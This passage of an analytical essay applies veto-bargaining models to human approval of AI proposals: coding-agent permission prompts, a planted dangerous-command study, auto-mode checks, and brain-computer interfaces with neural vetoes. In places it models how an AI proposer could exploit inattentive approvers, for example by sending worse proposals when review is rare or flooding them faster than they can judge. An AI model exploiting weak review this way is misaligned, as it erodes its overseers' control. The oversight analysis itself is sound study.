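The next table shows what happens to the measures when the two parties in the example exchange roles and the outcome falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

| Measure | Party at 0.3, as vetoer | Party at 1, as proposer | Party at 0.3, as proposer | Party at 1, as vetoer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
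| Banzhaf measure | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsiveness | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gain over the fallback | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Distance from ideal | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |

Both parties do better as proposer than as vetoer. But in either role, the outcome depends on what the party at 0.3 wants, and small changes in what the party at 1 wants never affect it. The party at 0.3 wants the smaller change, so it limits how far the outcome can move when it has the veto and proposes only a modest change when it makes the offer. How much the outcome responds to each party depends more here on what the parties want than on which rights they hold.

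The veto test is right only if control means being able to keep the fallback against anyone who wants to change it. A vetoer at 0.9 has this ability even though it would accept the proposer's ideal outcome. If control instead means that the outcome depends on what a party wants, the test is right about the vetoer at 0.3 but wrong about the one at 0.9.

The proposal test is right only if control means choosing among the changes that the other party would accept. The party at 1 could have had any outcome from 0 to 0.6 and chose the one it liked best. As Tsebelis argued, that choice matters less when the winset is smaller.

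## Approval by someone who does not examine the proposal

In most of the models so far, the vetoer compares the proposal with the fallback without any effort. But a real approver has to read the budget, the candidate's publications or the terms of the fund. If an AI sends a forty-page prospectus every month, the owner of the savings may decide that reading it isn't worth an evening. Unlike the vetoer in the cherry-picking model, who sometimes couldn't judge a proposal, a busy approver is able to judge it but has to decide whether to make the effort.

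### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but the top executives may dominate the board. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions suggest.

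In their model, an approver and a proposer can carry out at most one project. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that neither party would choose a project blindly. The approver becomes informed with probability *E* and the proposer with probability *e*. An informed approver chooses their own favourite project. If only the proposer is informed, the proposer recommends their own favourite and the approver accepts it. If neither is informed, they carry out no project.

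The proposer's choice therefore stands with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the approver is informed 10 per cent of the time and the proposer 90 per cent of the time, this is

(1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 81 per cent.

The approver decides in another 10 per cent of cases, and in the remaining 9 per cent there is no project. The approver could overrule the proposer every time, but usually knows too little to see a reason to do so.

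The approver in this model has more than a veto, because an informed approver can pick any project. Suppose the approver's favourite is worth 10 to them and the proposer's favourite is worth 6 to them on average. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, the approver can expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.86. An approver who could only say yes or no would get 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Reading the proposal wouldn't change their answer, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the proposer's favourite is never worse for the approver than no project. An approver who can't choose an alternative therefore has less reason to study the proposal.

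The attorney Arthur Sidney argues in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that a government agency using AI can meet a rule requiring human review with a reviewer who lacks the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a reviewer has only formal authority.

### When approving unseen makes sense

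Approving a proposal unread is dangerous when some proposals are worse than the fallback. Suppose the owner gains 10 from a good portfolio and loses 20 from a bad one. Reading the documents always shows which it is, but the time and trouble subtract 1 from the owner's payoff. If the chance of a good portfolio is *c*, approving it unread is worth 10*c* − 20(1 − *c*) on average. Reading first is worth 10*c* − 1 on average, because the owner then refuses the bad ones.

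| Chance that the portfolio is good | Refuse unread | Approve unread | Read, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −18.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | −5 | 4 |
| 80% | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 97% | 0 | 9.1 | 8.7 |

In the last row the owner does best to approve without reading, even though about three portfolios in a hundred will be bad. In this example, when reading costs 1, it is worthwhile if the chance of a good portfolio is between 10 and 95 per cent. If reading costs 4, the range shrinks to between 40 and 80 per cent. If it costs more than about 6.7, the owner should never read, and should approve whenever the chance of a good portfolio is above two thirds.

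That chance depends on how close the two parties' interests are and on the AI's competence, since an AI that wants only what the owner wants can still pick a bad fund. The owner may also misjudge that chance. An owner who believes 97 per cent of the portfolios are good will approve them unread. If the true figure is 60 per cent, the owner loses 2 on average and could have gained 5 by reading. Bad investments may take years to show up, so the owner could keep making this mistake for a long time.

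Aghion and Tirole describe a precaution that takes less effort when one of the projects would harm the approver. If the proposer can prove facts about the projects, the approver can refuse to sign until the proposer proves that the proposed project is not the harmful one. For example, the owner of the savings might insist on proof that the money can be withdrawn within a month and leave the rest unread. The approved portfolio may still be far from the best one for the owner.

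### How often to look

A proposer who knows that nobody reads the proposals may start making worse ones. Suppose the company behind the AI earns 1 from a good portfolio, 3 from a bad one with high fees, and nothing if the owner refuses. The company would always propose the bad portfolio if the owner never read the proposals, and always the good one if the owner read them all. An owner who read them all would therefore never find one to refuse.

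In equilibrium, the owner reads two thirds of the proposals, and 5 per cent of proposals are bad. The company expects 3 × 1/3 = 1 from a bad proposal, the same as from a good one. The owner expects to lose 20 × 0.05 = 1 by not reading, which equals the cost of reading. The owner refuses only the bad proposals they read, about 3.3 per cent of the total, and so approves nearly 97 per cent.

If the company also loses 7 whenever the owner catches a bad proposal, perhaps because some owners then leave, the owner has to read only a fifth of the proposals to keep the share of bad ones at 5 per cent. The owner then refuses just 1 per cent of proposals, less than a third as many as before, but the veto restrains the company just as much.

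Making the documents easier to read also raises the approval rate. If the effort of reading is 0.2 instead of 1 and there is no penalty for being caught, the owner still reads two thirds of the proposals, but only 1 per cent of all proposals are bad. The approval rate rises to more than 99 per cent. These results hold only if the proposer responds to the chance of being caught. An AI that didn't would make the same share of bad proposals however often the owner read them.

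Aghion and Tirole give a reason why an approver might want to look less often. A proposer has to work to find out which project is best, and has less reason to do so if the approver will probably overrule the recommendation. Suppose the approver's favourite project is worth 1 to them, the proposer's favourite is worth α to them on average, and investigating costs the approver *E*². With suitable costs for the proposer, the two sides choose

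*E* = (1 − α*e*)/2 and *e* = 0.9(1 − *E*).

The approver investigates less when the proposer is well informed and interests are close, and the proposer investigates less when the approver often intervenes. Solving the two equations gives these results:

| Value of α | Approver informed | Proposer informed | Proposer's choice stands | Approver's net gain | Net gain if the approver never looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
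| 0.8 | 22% | 70% | 55% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 49% | 27% | 0.30 | 0.18 |

An approver whose interests are close to the proposer's would gain from being too busy to investigate, because the proposer would then work harder, but one whose interests are far from the proposer's would lose. This argument applies better to employees than to software, which may analyse the options just as thoroughly whether or not anyone is likely to overrule it.

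A proposer may also know something that would make the approver's investigation easier. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate shares this information only if the approver's favourite is likely enough to suit the subordinate too. If each side values the other's favourite equally in the example, the subordinate shares the information when α is 0.8 and withholds it when α is 0.2. Investigation therefore stays hard where the approver most needs it.

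### Consent, objection and deadlines

Under a consent rule, a proposal goes ahead only if the approver says yes, while under an objection rule it goes ahead unless the approver stops it. The difference matters most when the approver doesn't answer, because the proposal then goes ahead only under the objection rule.

Under the American constitution, a president's inaction can count as either approval or rejection. If the president neither signs nor returns a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law. But if Congress has prevented its return by adjourning, the bill dies.

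Suppose an owner receives 100 proposals, 80 good and 20 bad, and has time to read only 30 before the deadline. Those 30 have the same mix of good and bad as the full set, and the owner judges them correctly.

| Rule | Changes made if the owner reads 30 | Changes made if the owner reads 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, with no answer to unread proposals | 24 good, 0 bad | 12 good, 0 bad |
| Consent, with a yes to unread proposals | 80 good, 14 bad | 80 good, 17 bad |
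| Objection | 80 good, 14 bad | 80 good, 17 bad |

With a shorter deadline, the owner misses more good changes under a consent rule and lets in more bad ones under an objection rule. The consent rule protects the owner better than the objection rule only if the owner leaves unread proposals unanswered. If the owner clicks yes to clear the screen, the outcome is the same under both rules.

The better rule depends on how much harm a bad change does. If a good change adds 10 and a bad one subtracts 20, an owner who reads 30 proposals gains 240 when each change needs approval and 520 under the objection rule. If a bad change subtracts 100, the owner loses 600 under the objection rule.

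A proposer gains from a short deadline and a long document when silence means yes, but may press for a quick answer when silence means no, because delay then works against the proposer. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, because a superior in a hurry can't investigate thoroughly. They mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they took no interest in it before receiving it. An approver who starts investigating earlier is in a stronger position, but may spend time on a proposal that never comes.

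Some objection rules let the approver step in only after the work has begun, an arrangement Aghion and Tirole call "contingent delegation". Suppose the approver loses 5 by stopping a project and switching to a better one. The approver will intervene if the better project is worth 10 more, but not if it is worth only 2 more. The proposer can therefore get away with small departures from what the approver wants. A right to object afterwards is useless if the action can't be undone, as with a deleted file.

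An extra veto can make change harder, as Tsebelis argued, but when several superiors must all agree to stop a subordinate, each additional superior makes it easier for the subordinate to proceed. Approvers who share the benefit of intervening also have less reason to examine the proposal. If reading it would save ten shareholders a total of 5 but cost the reader 1, any shareholder who read it would spend 1 to save 0.5, so nobody reads it.

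### What people approve when coding agents ask

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, ask for permission so often that they produce a lot of data on approval. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

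Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier Anthropic finding that users approved 93 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97 per cent in August. Both figures leave out requests that users had arranged not to see. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

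The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. A plan covers many later actions, and there are far fewer plans than commands, so it makes sense to spend more time on each plan. Users can also reject a plan to get a better one, whereas refusing a command may only hold up the work. But the rejection rates alone can't rule out that Claude's plans are worse than its commands.

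A high approval rate doesn't show whether people refuse the right requests, so Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the study replaced one ordinary permission request with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not that it measured their response to this command, and approving it did no harm. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more earlier requests.

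An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and let through only six that they had stopped. The check is part of Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for approval. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and less reason to read carefully. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent, but 13.6 per cent may not be a good estimate of what developers catch in code they care about.

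Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, and people refuse 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones and 3 per cent of the others. Fewer than one refusal in 200 would then stop a dangerous command. The other refusals may still be sensible, because a harmless command can waste time or do something the user didn't ask for.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a database in live use, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen the mode themselves, and people may prefer manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*,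 for example, describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to reviewing each item when Claude's work touches other teams.

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to rely less on approving each step and more on interrupting when they object. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among users with about 750. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns instead of 5, so they were still watching some of the work.

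### Steering and approving

Approval rates also don't measure what people do before a proposal exists. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but "humans remain involved".

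Someone who tells an agent to try a different method, or writes part of the change, helps decide what the proposal will be, so in the setter model that person is partly a proposer. The 88 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of human control than an equally high approval rate would be. But it counts a short hint the same as a day's work, and it doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the finished code.

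OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measured how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. In October they completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Researchers still chose those tasks. As agents need less help, choosing the task may become the main way people influence the result, apart from approving it.

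Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, found that with AI the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90 per cent of Claude Code's code, and Anthropic says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. An approver without such a model can check a particular change but may not be able to tell how it affects the rest of the code.

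### What a high approval rate can mean

People may approve 97 per cent of requests because nearly all the requests are good. Anthropic thinks most of them are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, approving them quickly is sensible, and a lower approval rate would mostly mean wasted time.

The possibility of a veto may also have improved the proposals before they were submitted, as it does in the setter model, where the vetoer never refuses an offer. The owner who reads two thirds of the proposals also approves nearly 97 per cent of them. Aghion and Tirole add that superiors who deal repeatedly with the same subordinate can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Such a superior would approve nearly all proposals and still control the decisions they care about most.

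Or people may be approving commands without looking at them. The experiment with planted commands supports this explanation but is also compatible with the first. If dangerous commands are rare enough, a person who catches 13.6 per cent of them may still approve very few dangerous ones.

Researchers could check the quality of approved proposals by having experts carefully re-read a random sample. If the experts would have refused 1 per cent of them, the approvers missed little, but if they would have refused 20 per cent, the approval rate mostly reflects a lack of examination. The researchers should also mix in some refused proposals, without telling the experts which they are, to see whether the approvers refused the right ones.

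A good result in that test wouldn't show whether the proposals were good because of the veto. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign users or tasks to different chances of having a proposal examined, then compare what the agent proposes before anyone approves or blocks it. If the proposals get worse when fewer are examined, the veto was restraining the proposer. If they stay the same, the veto probably wasn't restraining it during that period. The veto might still have helped earlier, because a developer can use people's refusals to train the next version of a system. The effect of losing those refusals would appear only in later versions.

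## Brain-computer interfaces: what the user proposes and what the user approves

A developer who dislikes a coding agent's command can type a different one, but someone who is paralysed and can't speak clearly may need minutes to type a single sentence. A brain-computer interface can help such a person propose faster, by turning what they try to say into words, or approve faster, by letting them pick from an AI's suggestions.

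Applying the models of veto bargaining to these devices is an inference, since the experiments on them mostly measured speed and accuracy.

### From attempted speech to text

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a man known as T15 who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses people. Over nearly two years he used 256 implanted electrodes to communicate 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. His older methods were typing with a head-controlled mouse, at 6.3 words a minute, and communicating through expert interpreters, at 6.8.

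T15 decides what to say and tries to say it. Every 80 milliseconds, the software estimates which speech sounds he is attempting, and language models then convert these sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen as he goes. When he finishes, the software typically takes another 1.8 seconds to produce the final text. He can then correct the text, rate its accuracy, and choose whether the computer reads it aloud or types it into another program.

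In the terms used for legislatures, T15 originates the content and the software makes an amendable proposal about the wording. The software has a small influence. Suppose his brain signals fit an unusual word twice as well as a common one, but the common word is ten times as likely in that sentence. Software that combines both kinds of evidence will favour the common word by five to one.

T15 can catch such a mistake if he is willing to spend time on it. He rated 53.3 per cent of the sentences as correct straight away, corrected 12.9 per cent and left 26.1 per cent as mostly correct. He couldn't make corrections through the interface until 227 days after his surgery, but he may also have left many errors because fixing them wasn't worth the effort. A listener would have trouble guessing which part was wrong in one sentence he rated mostly correct, "he was also creating a video game for killer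 whales".

His ratings also affect later sentences, because the researchers train the software on the sentences he marks as correct. Careless approval would train it on the wrong words. Card and colleagues told him to approve a sentence only if it was exactly what he had tried to say, down to the difference between "cat" and "cats".

Paradromics, an American implant company, announced in September 2026 that its first participant had also moved from reading out the researchers' sentences to choosing her own. The participant, a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, used the device to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. The first sentence she chose herself was "Okay, I have a lot to say." Here too, the user originates the sentences and the software translates them.

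### Speech without a pause

Another system from the same laboratory at the University of California, Davis, removes the pause between trying to speak and being heard. Sergey Stavisky, who co-directs the laboratory, told UC Davis that the older system was like text messaging and the new one "more like a voice call". *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes how the new system turns a man's brain activity directly into a synthetic voice. He can change his intonation and sing short melodies with it. According to Scientific American, the system decodes the sounds he tries to make rather than words, and takes a new reading every 10 milliseconds.

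Someone writing a text message can read it before deciding whether to send it. The instant voice has no separate step for refusal, because the listener hears each sound as the user attempts it. The user can stop mid-word but can't take back what the listener has already heard.

The user can't take back words spoken by the instant voice, but ordinary speakers can't take back theirs either, so the user needn't have less control than they do. The software also has less chance to substitute a likelier word, because it reproduces sounds without choosing from a vocabulary. T15's text system gives the software more influence over the wording than the instant voice does, but it also gives him more power to veto the result.

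The system's remaining errors do reach the listener. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reported in November that the researchers had raised the share of intelligible words to 94 per cent by reanalysing earlier data, but outside experts still wanted tests in live conversation. Silence at least seems to be a dependable fallback. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* reports that the system stays quiet when the user coughs or when people talk nearby.

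The lack of a pause would matter more if the device picked up speech that the user only imagined. Paradromics has found distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech, and notes that people often silently rehearse and refine their words before deciding what to express. A device that voiced imagined speech immediately would take away that decision. The lack of a pause would matter even more if an AI completed the user's sentences, because other people would hear words that the user hadn't chosen and had no chance to reject.

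### Replies that Grok drafts

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and can't speak, was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant. He uses it to move a cursor and type. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that in 2025 Smith also began using Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to draft replies on the social network X.

Smith asked Grok to turn some text he gave it into full answers to people's questions. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said. Another time, a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loved horses. Smith chose an option that told the friend, in Smith's cloned voice, to buy her a bouquet of carrots. He called the idea creative and funny, and readily admitted that it wasn't his.

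For the answers on X, Smith supplied the material and Grok did much of the wording. In the carrots example, Grok also supplied the idea, and Smith chose from the options it offered. In both cases, he could reject every option or write something himself. The neurologist Eran Klein described the arrangement as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Tangermann also points out that Musk controls Neuralink, xAI and X, and asks whether he could influence what Smith says. The article gives no evidence that he has. But if a chatbot's company wanted users to say certain things, the right to refuse a draft would protect users only from drafts worse than saying nothing. Being able to write a reply without help would protect them more.

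### What it costs to write one's own reply

Suppose a user's ideal reply is at 0.3, the AI's is at 1, and sending nothing counts as 0. The AI has this information and offers one reply. The user can accept it, send nothing, or write a reply without the AI. Writing produces exactly what the user wants but takes *k* in time and effort.

If the user's loss is the squared distance from 0.3, sending nothing costs 0.3² = 0.09. The user will therefore accept a reply at *x* only if

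(*x* − 0.3)² is no more than the smaller of *k* and 0.09.

When *k* is less than 0.09, the AI can move the reply as far as 0.3 + √*k*. The reply ends up at 0.4 if *k* is 0.01 and at 0.5 if *k* is 0.04. When *k* is 0.09 or more, writing is no better for the user than silence, and the reply ends up at 0.6, as in the setter model. The user's ability to write quickly therefore limits the AI even if the user accepts every draft.

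T15's figures suggest how much an implant could change this. Suppose the effort of writing a reply is 0.09 at 6.3 words a minute and is proportional to the time it takes. At 56 words a minute, about nine times as fast, the effort is about 0.01. The outcome then falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which is a third as far from what the user wants. The starting value of 0.09 is invented, and a tired user may find a minute of attempted speech harder than a minute with a head mouse, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on these numbers.

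Being able to write a reply can help a user more when their veto protects them less. A user at 0.5 who can only accept or refuse gets a reply at 1. If that user can write a reply with an effort of 0.01, they get one at 0.6. The fallback, silence, then no longer affects the result, so the AI would gain nothing by making silence more awkward.

The AI can move a reply further from the user's ideal if its suggestions are good in other ways. Suppose a joke like the one about carrots adds 0.05 to a reply's value for the user at 0.3. If the effort of writing a reply alone takes away 0.01, the user will accept anything up to 0.3 + √0.06, or about 0.54, instead of 0.4. The user is no worse off than when writing alone, but the AI gets a reply much closer to its own ideal.

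Reading the suggestions also takes effort. If the AI always offers the least the user would accept, the user gains nothing by accepting and loses the time spent reading. A user who foresees this will stop reading the suggestions. For users to keep reading, the AI has to leave them some of the gain, and they need some reason to expect that it will.

Whoever designs the interface can change *k*, the effort of writing a reply. If hiding the keyboard behind three extra menus raises *k* from 0.01 to 0.04, the reply moves from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the user can still refuse every draft. Users may also raise *k* themselves if they get out of practice at writing without help.

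### Sharing control of a cursor or a robotic arm

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a system that reads brain activity through a cap and uses an AI "copilot" to infer what the user is trying to do and help do it. Researchers call this shared autonomy because the software combines the user's decoded signal with its own estimate of the user's goal.

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes tests with four participants, one of whom was paralysed from the waist down. They had to move a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second, and use a robotic arm to move four blocks. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the copilot improved cursor control 3.9 times for the paralysed participant and 2.1 times for the others. The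 paralysed participant couldn't finish the block task without the copilot, but finished it in about six and a half minutes with its help.

These are large gains, though the 3.9 comes from one person. The researchers also set the tasks, and everyone knew which targets the cursor should reach. The copilot helped people reach these assigned goals, but the results don't show whether it would help as faithfully with goals people chose for themselves.

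A copilot can improve a user's aim while also shifting the outcome toward its own guess. Suppose a user aims at 0.3, but the decoded signal is 0.1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so the average squared error is 0.04. Now suppose the software places the cursor midway between the signal and the copilot's guess. If the guess is 0.3, the cursor lands at 0.2 or 0.4, and the error falls to 0.01. If the copilot always guesses 0.5, the cursor lands at 0.3 or 0.5, and the error is 0.02. That is still half the error without help, so a user could welcome a copilot that moved the average outcome from 0.3 to 0.4.

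UCLA Samueli does not describe a separate step where participants approved the copilot's guess, so presumably they could object only by steering differently. In the midpoint example, if the copilot kept guessing 1, the user would have to aim at −0.4 to land at 0.3. The user could not do this if the interface ignored signals below 0.

T15's system also has milder forms of shared control. He selects on-screen buttons by looking at them, and the software gently pulls the gaze cursor towards the centre of a nearby button. This helps him hit the button he wants, but only if the interface includes that button.

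The table compares the systems.

| System | Who originates the content | Who lists options | Who chooses | Who can stop it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T15's speech-to-text | T15 | Software ranks possible wordings | Software, subject to T15's corrections | T15, before sending or voicing the text | The text goes no further |
| UC Davis instant voice | The user | Nobody | The user | The user, by no longer trying to speak | Silence |
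| Paradromics implant | The participant | Software interprets her speech signals | The participant chooses what to say | The participant, by not trying to speak | Her remaining natural speech |
| Smith with Grok | Smith or Grok | Grok | Smith | Smith, by not sending the reply | His own typed words, or no reply |
| UCLA copilot | Researchers set the task | Copilot infers the likely goal | User and copilot together | The user, by steering differently | Unaided control, if the user can manage it |

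### When proposals come faster than decisions

In most of these systems the user sets the pace. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, expects implants to let future users question and control AI models more effectively, which would let them make proposals faster. But an AI can speed up too. If it made ten proposals a second and the user needed five seconds to judge one, the user could examine only one in fifty. The other 49 would go ahead or lapse according to some default, and whoever chose which one the user saw would have a good deal of control over the user's veto.

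Even a simple refusal takes time. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) timed 33 people telling a robot to stop when they saw it make a mistake. Measured from when the robot's program began the action, they took an average of 4.7 seconds with one design of robot eyes and 5.5 seconds with another. The quickest took about 2.4 seconds, so all of them might have been too late if the robot had finished each action in two seconds, although people would probably also notice a faster movement sooner.

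An implant or a cap might save some of this time by detecting the person's refusal in the brain, so they needn't say it. Research on how people cancel their own movements and on how the brain responds to a mistake bears on whether such a neural veto could work.

### Cancelling a movement

A slow electrical signal called the readiness potential can begin to build in the brain more than a second before someone makes a spontaneous movement. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet found that it starts several hundred milliseconds before people are aware of deciding to move. Some researchers concluded that by the time people become aware of the decision, they can no longer control it.

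*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, an account by the group that built the equipment, describes how Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this. Ten people played a game against a computer. They won a point if they pressed a floor button while a light was green and lost one if they pressed it after the light turned red. At first the computer turned the light red at random times. Then it used the player's brain signals to predict a movement and tried to turn the light red just before the player moved.

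The computer failed to catch about two thirds of the presses with random timing and about one third with predictions. But the players could often still stop. If the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active, they rarely moved at all. If it came later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, though they sometimes stopped before reaching the button.

When a player didn't move after a red light, the computer might have detected a real intention to move or raised a false alarm. To tell these apart, the researchers looked for another brain signal that accompanies preparation for movement. They found it in these trials but not after red lights shown at random, so at least some of the players had prepared to move and then cancelled.

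The 200 milliseconds is an average, and the limit probably varies from one movement to the next. *Probing for Intentions* reports an estimate of about 130 milliseconds from another method. Under either estimate, people can still cancel a movement for most of the time the readiness potential is building.

This is encouraging for human self-control, but it is a warning to designers of fast interfaces. A device that acted as soon as the signal began, a second before the movement, would take away about 0.8 seconds in which the person could still change their mind. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* therefore advises against triggering critical actions this way. If someone abandons one in twenty of the movements they prepare, the device would carry out the abandoned movement along with the other nineteen.

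People probably couldn't solve the problem by learning to control the signal. *Suppress Me if You Can* found no evidence that participants could keep their readiness potentials small while moving, even when they were asked to and got feedback on the size. If people can't hold back the signal when they move, it is a poor way for them to give consent.

The game is also weak evidence about how people would veto an AI's proposal. The players were both proposer and vetoer, since they cancelled movements they had started themselves. They stopped when a red light came on, so they didn't have to judge whether pressing the button was a good idea. A person judging an AI's investment plan would have to understand it first, and the last 200 milliseconds would matter only after that. According to Neuroscience News' *Do We Have Free Will?*, the researchers planned to study more complex decisions next.

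### Brain signals that mark an error

When a person notices a mistake, even someone else's, their brain produces a brief electrical pattern called an error-related potential. Software can often detect it within half a second of the person seeing the error. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used this signal to correct a robot called Baxter.

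A light showed the observer which of two objects Baxter should pick. Baxter then moved its arm sideways to show which one it had chosen. If the software detected an error signal, Baxter switched to the other object, and otherwise it carried on. The observers had no training and didn't have to press anything. Five people took part in the sessions where their brain signals controlled the robot, and the researchers analysed data from four, leaving out one who had been meditating.

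With only two objects, Baxter keeps its first choice if the software detects no error and switches to the other object if it detects one. It therefore ends up with the right object exactly when the software reads the observer correctly, so its final success rate equals the accuracy of the reading, however good its first choices were.

Forbes (2017) reported that Baxter was accurate 64.88 per cent of the time using the first error signal, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But in the sessions where people controlled Baxter, the researchers had programmed its first choice to be right 70 per cent of the time, so it would have done better by ignoring the observer. The same problem arises in the off-switch game, where a robot should defer only if the human's answer is reliable enough compared with its own judgement.

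Salazar-Gomez and colleagues also found that people produced a second error signal when Baxter misread the first, and that software could often recognise the second more easily than the first. If Baxter switched again after each second signal, its success rate would equal the software's accuracy in reading that signal. They tested this second correction only on recordings, not while the robot was moving.

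Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed thirteen articles and found average accuracies between 54 and 87.2 per cent. All the experiments took place in laboratories, and in most of them the researchers made the robot err in 20 to 35 per cent of trials, much more often than people would tolerate from a robot at work.

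This matters for a brain signal that stops a robot. Suppose the software is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the robot has made a mistake.

| In 1,000 actions | Mistakes stopped | Good actions stopped | Share of stops that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mistakes | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 10 mistakes | 8 | 198 | 4% |

If mistakes are rare, nearly every stop interrupts a good action. Those interruptions might be acceptable for a robot that could crush someone's hand, but in most other uses people would soon switch the system off.

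One study in the review did consider emergencies, in which an assembly robot crushed or dropped objects or moved unexpectedly. The study analysed participants' brain signals afterwards, so the signals didn't stop the robot. The participants had never worked with robots, and according to the review, experienced operators might respond differently.

The signals also get weaker when people are busy or bored. In one experiment, participants who did mental arithmetic while controlling a robot arm showed smaller responses when it stopped unexpectedly. In another, some participants got bored while guiding a robot through a virtual maze, and their responses also shrank. A neural veto would therefore work poorly for inattentive approvers, who need the most help.

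Surprise is also different from refusal. The bouquet of carrots might have surprised Smith, but he liked it. An owner who has come to expect high fees might show no error signal when an AI proposes another expensive fund. In Baxter's case, the experimenters had told the observer which answer was right, so anything unexpected was also wrong.

It may therefore be better to use the error signal to pause the robot and then let the person decide deliberately. In another study that Achanccaray and colleagues review, a detected error signal prompted the supervisor to choose the robot's drilling target with a hand gesture. The robot reached the right target 97.3 per cent of the time, although the software detected the error signals with an average accuracy of only about 54 per cent. Just two people took part in the error-signal test. But the division of work makes sense, because a false alarm takes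 up a moment of the supervisor's time and doesn't send the robot to the wrong place.

Researchers have also used error signals to train robots rather than stop them. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) took recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes and used them to simulate feedback for a robot in training. Such feedback can improve a robot's later proposals but can't veto its current action. The robot's makers can also learn from it what people dislike, which may weaken a person's bargaining position if the robot doesn't share that person's aims.

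### Limits set in advance

People who can set goals and limits beforehand may not need to judge every proposal. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a system by Douglas and colleagues in which users can either control robots directly or give them a general goal and leave the details to software. Giving the software more autonomy reduced the users' workload without making the robots less accurate. Gerardi, Maestri and Monzón make a similar point about chief executives and senior officials, who must delegate because their time is limited.

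This is a strong reply, because software can apply a limit as quickly as it can make proposals, and because the user pays the cost of setting it only once. In the earlier example, writing one reply cost 0.09, and the AI could get 0.6. Suppose the user can instead spend 0.09 on a rule that fixes 100 replies at 0.3. If the AI offers *x* for all of them, the user will accept only if

100 × (*x* − 0.3)² is no more than 0.09.

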